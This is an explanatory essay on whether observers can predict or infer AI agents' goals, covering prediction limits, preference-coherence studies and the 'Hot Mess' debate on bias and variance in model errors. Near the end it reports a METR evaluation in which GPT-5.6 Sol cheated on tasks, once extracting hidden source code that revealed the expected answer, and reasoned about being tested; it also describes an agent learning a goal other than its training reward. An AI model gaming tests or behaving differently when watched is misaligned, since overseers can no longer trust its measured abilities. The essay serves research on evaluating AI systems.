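An observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent maximises it perfectly, may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an agent whose decisions follow from a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the payoffs, but not the world model.

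One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40 per cent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. All of these recover on treatment 1, and half of them recover on treatment 0. Suppose the AI moves to a clinic where another drug puts every patient's blood pressure at that level. Nothing changes for the original 40 per cent, but nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond at the new level, so the AI may believe anything about them. Its estimate of the recovery rate among all patients could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent for treatment 1, and from 20 to 80 per cent for treatment 0. Treatment 1's estimated advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't say which treatment the AI will choose.

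If 80 per cent of patients had already been at that level, with treatment 1 curing all of them and treatment 0 curing a quarter, the ranges would be 80 to 100 per cent and 20 to 40 per cent. They don't overlap, so the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0. In general, the more the new conditions resemble those the AI has already encountered, the more of its decisions an observer can rule out. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range.

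Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions, which widens the range in the original example.

| What the observer assumes about the AI | Believed advantage of treatment 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its world model is exactly right in the original environment | −40 to +80 |
| Its probabilities there may be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1) | −55 to +88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90 per cent of recoveries | −64 to +82 |
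| It pursues a proxy with no known relation to recovery | −100 to +100 |

If the AI reliably chooses the better option only when it is better by some margin, an observer can rule out a goal only when the AI rejects an option that would serve that goal better by more than that margin.

The observer can't answer some questions however long they watch. If the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure will be different in the new clinic, and not how they will differ, the observer can't rule out any decision. The observer also can't tell from behaviour whether the AI believes it is treating people fairly, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. If 60 per cent of a group recover, the AI may believe that membership of the other group would have lowered that figure by 60 points, raised it by 40 or made no difference. The observer can learn more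 about the AI's beliefs about harm. In the original environment, the AI must believe that at most 40 per cent of patients would recover on treatment 0 but not on treatment 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows everything the agent will do and has to infer its goal. Bellot and colleagues instead assume that the observer knows the goal and has to predict the agent's behaviour. Real observers usually have to infer the agent's goal, planner and beliefs together.

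### Data that would narrow the answer

The easiest way to get more evidence about an agent's goals is to ask. But an answer is also behaviour, so the observer has to assume that the agent is honest and knows its own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that what people say about themselves is stable enough. The order of questions in a survey changes the answers, and when Slovic and Tversky argued with people in 1974 about which choice was rational in a puzzle, some changed their minds. Stated goals can still rule out many explanations, since a beginner who says he wants to win, and is pleased when he does, is unlikely to be trying to lose.

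Interventions test beliefs and goals more directly. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, playing poker against Bob, holds a full house that only four tens can beat. She calls rather than folding. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If an experimenter showed her Bob's hand, the two explanations would predict different choices. The equivalent for Bellot and colleagues' medical AI would be to set some patients' blood pressure and let the AI learn the results. Both experiments still need a normative assumption, because an Alice who works against her own wishes would still mislead the experimenter.

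An observer could also inspect how the agent decides. If Alice were a program, her code might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below a half. Reading the code would show which of the two goals she had without another hand of poker. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states more generally that someone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. This holds only if different rewards would make the planner behave differently, so it fails for a planner that ignores its reward.

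Inspection also requires knowing what the parts of the program represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a brain has no labels. The observer would have to test each interpretation by experiment, for example by changing the cards and seeing whether the supposed estimate changes with them.

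## Whether trained AI systems behave as if they maximise a goal

Methods for inferring an agent's goal assume that the agent has one. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, which learn to predict human writing and are then trained to follow instructions and complete tasks, have a goal. They disagree even more about the far more capable systems that may come later.

Some researchers expect capable systems to act like coherent maximisers, whose choices all serve one stable set of goals. Steve Omohundro gave an early argument for this in 2008. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a pound for each swap it likes. If it starts with C, it will pay to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, ending with C again but three pounds poorer. An agent that notices such losses has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that consistency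 requires very little, since even a robot that only twitches is consistent, because it maximises a utility function that rewards twitching.

More recently, a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argued that solving a new problem takes a long chain of steps, and that the industry is deliberately building systems that can stay on course throughout. If a task takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system must get each step right 99.93 per cent of the time to succeed in half its attempts. A system that corrects its own mistakes can make more of them and still succeed, but it must keep checking its progress against a goal. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to pursue a given task effectively, but a much weaker reason to expect them to pursue the same goal across tasks.

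Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that AI systems single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these characters instead of giving the model a new goal. He still thinks AI is dangerous, and a system doesn't need one overriding goal to do harm. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

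Defenders of the maximiser view can reply that present systems provide little evidence about how far more capable ones will behave. Today's models may have conflicting motivations only because they are too weak to notice or resolve the conflicts. That could be right, but then today's models also give little support to the maximiser view, which has to rest on arguments like Omohundro's.

### The training reward and the learned goal

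Even a system that pursues a goal need not pursue its training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters). In a simple version, the adjustment after each action is

change = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward determines how much the algorithm strengthens or weakens a tendency. As Alex Turner stressed in a 2022 essay, this process does not require the model to want the reward or even know that it exists. Training favours whatever tendencies produce high-reward actions in the training situations.

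In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward, so no amount of further training on those levels could have favoured one goal over the other. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

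Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that as training drives a model's error towards zero, the model becomes a perfect optimiser that is perfectly aligned with the training goal. This holds for the situations that training covers. The agent in the coin game did very well in training, and its error appeared only when the levels changed.

The reward can also differ from what the developers wanted, as when officials in Hanoi paid for rats' tails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore divide a model's consistent error into two parts:

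bias = (behaviour's departure from the training objective) + (training objective's departure from the intended one)

If developers want correct code but reward code that passes their tests, a model that writes code only to pass the tests has learned what they rewarded, and the error is entirely in the reward. In the coin game, the reward was right but the agent learned something else. Developers can fix the code problem with better scoring, while the coin problem calls for more varied training levels.

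### The comparison with evolution

People who expect learned goals to differ from the training reward often cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception and eat sweets that harm their health. If selection for one quantity produced creatures that want other things, training might do the same. The fig wasps' habit of laying sons first is a similar case, since it fails in overcrowded figs.

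Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that comparing AI training to human evolution mixes up two levels. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns from its own experience, not from how many descendants the person will have. Training repeatedly adjusts the AI model itself. Pope thinks this is more like learning during a person's life, which is driven by pleasure, pain and other signals in the brain. Engineers can also add new situations to the training, test the result and train again, whereas selection could not prepare people for contraception before it existed.

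Other critics question whether evolution failed at all. Jacob Cannell pointed out in 2023 that there are about eight billion humans, a remarkable success by the standard of fitness. Defenders of the comparison can answer that people in many rich countries now have fewer than two children each, although they could feed more.

Pope's objection is a good reason not to use evolution to estimate how likely a mismatch is in AI training. The comparison shows that a mismatch is possible, but the coin game shows this more directly. Evolution also gives some reason to doubt that training will produce a single-minded maximiser, because the most intelligent species it produced has many loosely connected wants. But AI systems could be more likely to pursue their score than our ancestors were to pursue genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness, while a language model has read a great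 deal about tests, rewards and how to cheat on them.

### Stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit together. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders and asked repeatedly, which gave a probability of choosing each outcome. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average:

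P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

Larger language models had clearer and more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in Omohundro's argument, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were made by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

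Newer models show the same consistency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every area. But these rankings come from stated choices, and when the paper tested them against the models' behaviour, it reports a gap. This is a serious problem for the maximiser view, which is a claim about behaviour.

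The way the models are questioned also makes them look more coherent in some respects. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swap the order. The analysis treats this as indifference, although the model was responding to the position of the options. The models also had no way to answer that two outcomes were equally good. Nor can the test show where a consistent ranking came from, since a model that imitated the opinions of one consistent person would also pass.

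Rankings are also easier to keep consistent than amounts. Suppose a model judges that a traveller would pay 40 dollars more for flight A than for flight B, 30 dollars more for B than for C, and 50 dollars more for A than for C. These judgements all fit the ranking A, B, C, but the third figure should be 70. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels from six language models and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging what another person would want, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. It does show that a consistent ranking is not enough to predict choices between gambles, which also depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

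### Tests of goal-directed action

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a test to distinguish these two cases. They measured each model's relevant abilities on small subtasks, calculated how well it could do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared that result with its actual performance.

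For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks, but can measure each block only roughly. Choosing blocks at random would score 20 points. The model's results on the subtasks suggest that it could score 80 by measuring each block several times, but it measures each one once and scores 65. It has achieved three-quarters of the improvement it was capable of.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The shortfall might still be a lack of ability, because combining several skills over a long task may itself be a skill that the subtasks don't measure. The experimenters also supplied the goals, so the results show how fully a model pursues an assigned goal, not whether it has goals of its own.

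*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) altered an agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that required intermediate steps. But its behaviour was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant features that resembled a goal. The effect of difficulty could reflect limited ability. The effect of irrelevant features is better evidence that the agent is not a coherent maximiser, because a coherent maximiser would have no reason to respond to them.

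### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a 2024 definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a maze with some cheese. If the mouse heads for the cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the score depends on which goal the observer tests. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. With two mice, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation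 quickly becomes unmanageable.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on the observer's choice of goals and options, but the mouse's behaviour doesn't. Suppose one observer thinks the mouse wants cheese and another thinks it follows anything yellow. They can put white cheese at one end of the maze and a yellow block at the other, and at least one of them will predict wrongly. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, no test of this kind can tell them apart, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. The argument therefore weakens an absolute claim, such as "this system is 70 per cent goal-directed", more than a claim that one stated model predicts better than another. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

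Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to identify a system's goals from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the evidence is weak. Networks with very different parameters can behave in the same way, and an observer could probably have identified the task by giving each network a few inputs and looking at its outputs.

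### Bias and variance in AI errors

Foragers can miss the best length of stay in one direction or at random, and AI systems' errors can differ in the same way. Hägele and colleagues apply a standard formula to many attempts at the same task:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how much the results differ from each other. In the patch habitat where the best stay is 10 minutes, the formula gives the following:

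| Stays (minutes) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 10 or 16, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". They reason that it will be low for an AI system that consistently pursues the wrong goal and high for one that fails in a different way each time.

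Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, which were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

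Larger models made fewer errors from both bias and variance. In the Qwen3 family, the share of error from variance fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate the steps of a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

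Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent often can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable but wrong goal. They consider badly chosen training rewards a relatively greater danger.

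### How much the share from variance reveals

A high share from variance is weaker evidence against maximising than it seems. For the software repairs, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Suppose a model passes a given test with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1, so

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

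Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so variance accounts for 90 per cent of the error in a model that passes the test 90 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent in one that passes 10 per cent of the time. Over many tests, variance's share of the error is roughly the chance that a second attempt will pass a test that the first attempt failed.

By the same calculation, a softmax agent that picks the better of two options 99.3 per cent of the time gets 99.3 per cent of its error from variance, although it is nearly a perfect maximiser. For an agent that chooses at random, the share is 50 per cent. The measure describes only the failures that remain, so a system with few failures could still be pursuing its target relentlessly even if most of its error comes from variance.

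RobertM similarly objects that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent. A co-author of the paper agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein defends the measure. He argues that if such a model pursues a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal will at least vary between copies of the model and over time. He makes an exception for a model whose training rewarded the wrong goal.

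Bias can also come from a lack of knowledge or ability rather than a wrong goal. Suppose a model doesn't know which of four answers is right and always gives each a 25 per cent chance. Its answers never vary, so all its error counts as bias. RobertM applies this point to the small models that imitated a search procedure, whose bias came from lack of ability.

Critics also dispute the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Researchers could test this by giving people the same questions and checking whether their longer attempts also vary more.

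RobertM points out that in the Gemma 3 family, variance made up a smaller share of error in larger models for four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the paper's three main comparisons show more capable systems making less consistent errors. But one of those two is a survey of how intelligent and coherent people think various animals, people, organisations and AI models are, and it doesn't measure errors. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the result for longer tasks their most robust and describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

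RobertM also rejects any extrapolation from these experiments to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sohl-Dickstein answers that trends in small models' prediction errors have often held for much larger models, and that he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. That record is a reason to take measurements seriously, but it covers only the size of the errors. There is no such record for the share of error that comes from variance, and whether that share trends up or down depends on how difficult the question is.

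### Other evidence on consistent and inconsistent failure

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a different pattern on factual questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total. But these errors do not look like the pursuit of a goal. One model always answered that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal (the correct answer is magnesium), perhaps because the same mistake appears on many websites.

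Newer work on agents that use software tools gives more support to Hägele and colleagues. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated attempts at the same tasks by 11 families of leading models. On some tasks a model always took the same wrong approach, which suggests a lack of ability. On others it sometimes succeeded and sometimes drifted away from the approach that usually worked. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of unproductive behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model's memory filling up.

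*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that a model may fail inconsistently because it loses track of an important instruction, does not look for information it needs, or weighs its values wrongly. A researcher could test this by repeating the instruction just before the model acts, then giving the model a way to ask for more information, and seeing which failures remain. The post predicts that few would, but nobody appears to have run the test.

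### A score that depends on the assumed goal

In June 2026, the AI testing organisation METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a measurement can depend on the goal an observer has in mind. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

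| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

A cheating attempt counts as a failure if the model's goal is to do the task as set, but as a success if its goal is a high score, which makes the estimate at least 24 times longer. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Other test results and the long-term trend suggested to METR that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure is probably misleading. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

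The cheating resembles what a maximiser of test scores would do, but it could also be a set of tricks that worked in training, which the model repeats without any general aim of scoring well. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by offering the model a new kind of shortcut that only sometimes raises the score. A score maximiser should use the shortcut only when it helps, while a model with a fixed habit should either miss it or use it regardless. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

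### Predictions on unseen tasks

Familiar tasks are a poor test of whether a system has a goal. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay, points out that a simple response to a stimulus looks like the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow set of circumstances. A thermostat reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees, but if someone opens a window, it will run the heating all day and never try to close the window. On unfamiliar tasks, a system that pursues a goal should behave differently from one that only responds to stimuli.

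| Test | If the system maximises one stable goal | If it has no single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a ranking to its stated choices, then see what it works for | The ranking predicts its effort | The ranking predicts its answers but not its effort |
| Block its usual route to an outcome | It finds another route | It repeats the old one or stops |
| Change its assigned character but not the payoffs | Its choices stay the same | Its choices change with the character |
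| Compare its failures on unrelated tasks | They tend to bring about the same outcome | They scatter or favour different outcomes |

Finding another route within one task would not show that a system has a goal connecting its tasks, since it could pursue each one skilfully without such a goal. The researcher should therefore infer the supposed goal from one set of tasks and use it to predict behaviour on another. Rival models should be tested in the same way. One rival might assume that the system pursues whatever goal its current instructions specify, and another that it acts as its assigned character would.

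Suppose a model has to choose which of two outcomes to work towards. Guessing would predict its choice half the time, and its choices vary enough that no method could predict more than 90 per cent of them. If a ranking fitted to the model's stated choices predicts 86 per cent of these decisions, it is 90 per cent complete, which would be strong support for the maximiser view. A ranking that predicts 54 per cent is only 10 per cent complete, however well it predicts the model's stated choices.

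Researchers could repeat the test on successive generations of AI systems, which would also address the objection that present systems are poor evidence about future ones. The single-goal model should improve relative to its rivals with each generation if capability brings coherence, while a model based on characters should keep its lead if Amodei is right. The results would be harder to interpret if the systems could detect that they were being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, and warns that later systems may learn to evade detection. Researchers would therefore have to include ordinary work that shows no signs of being a test.
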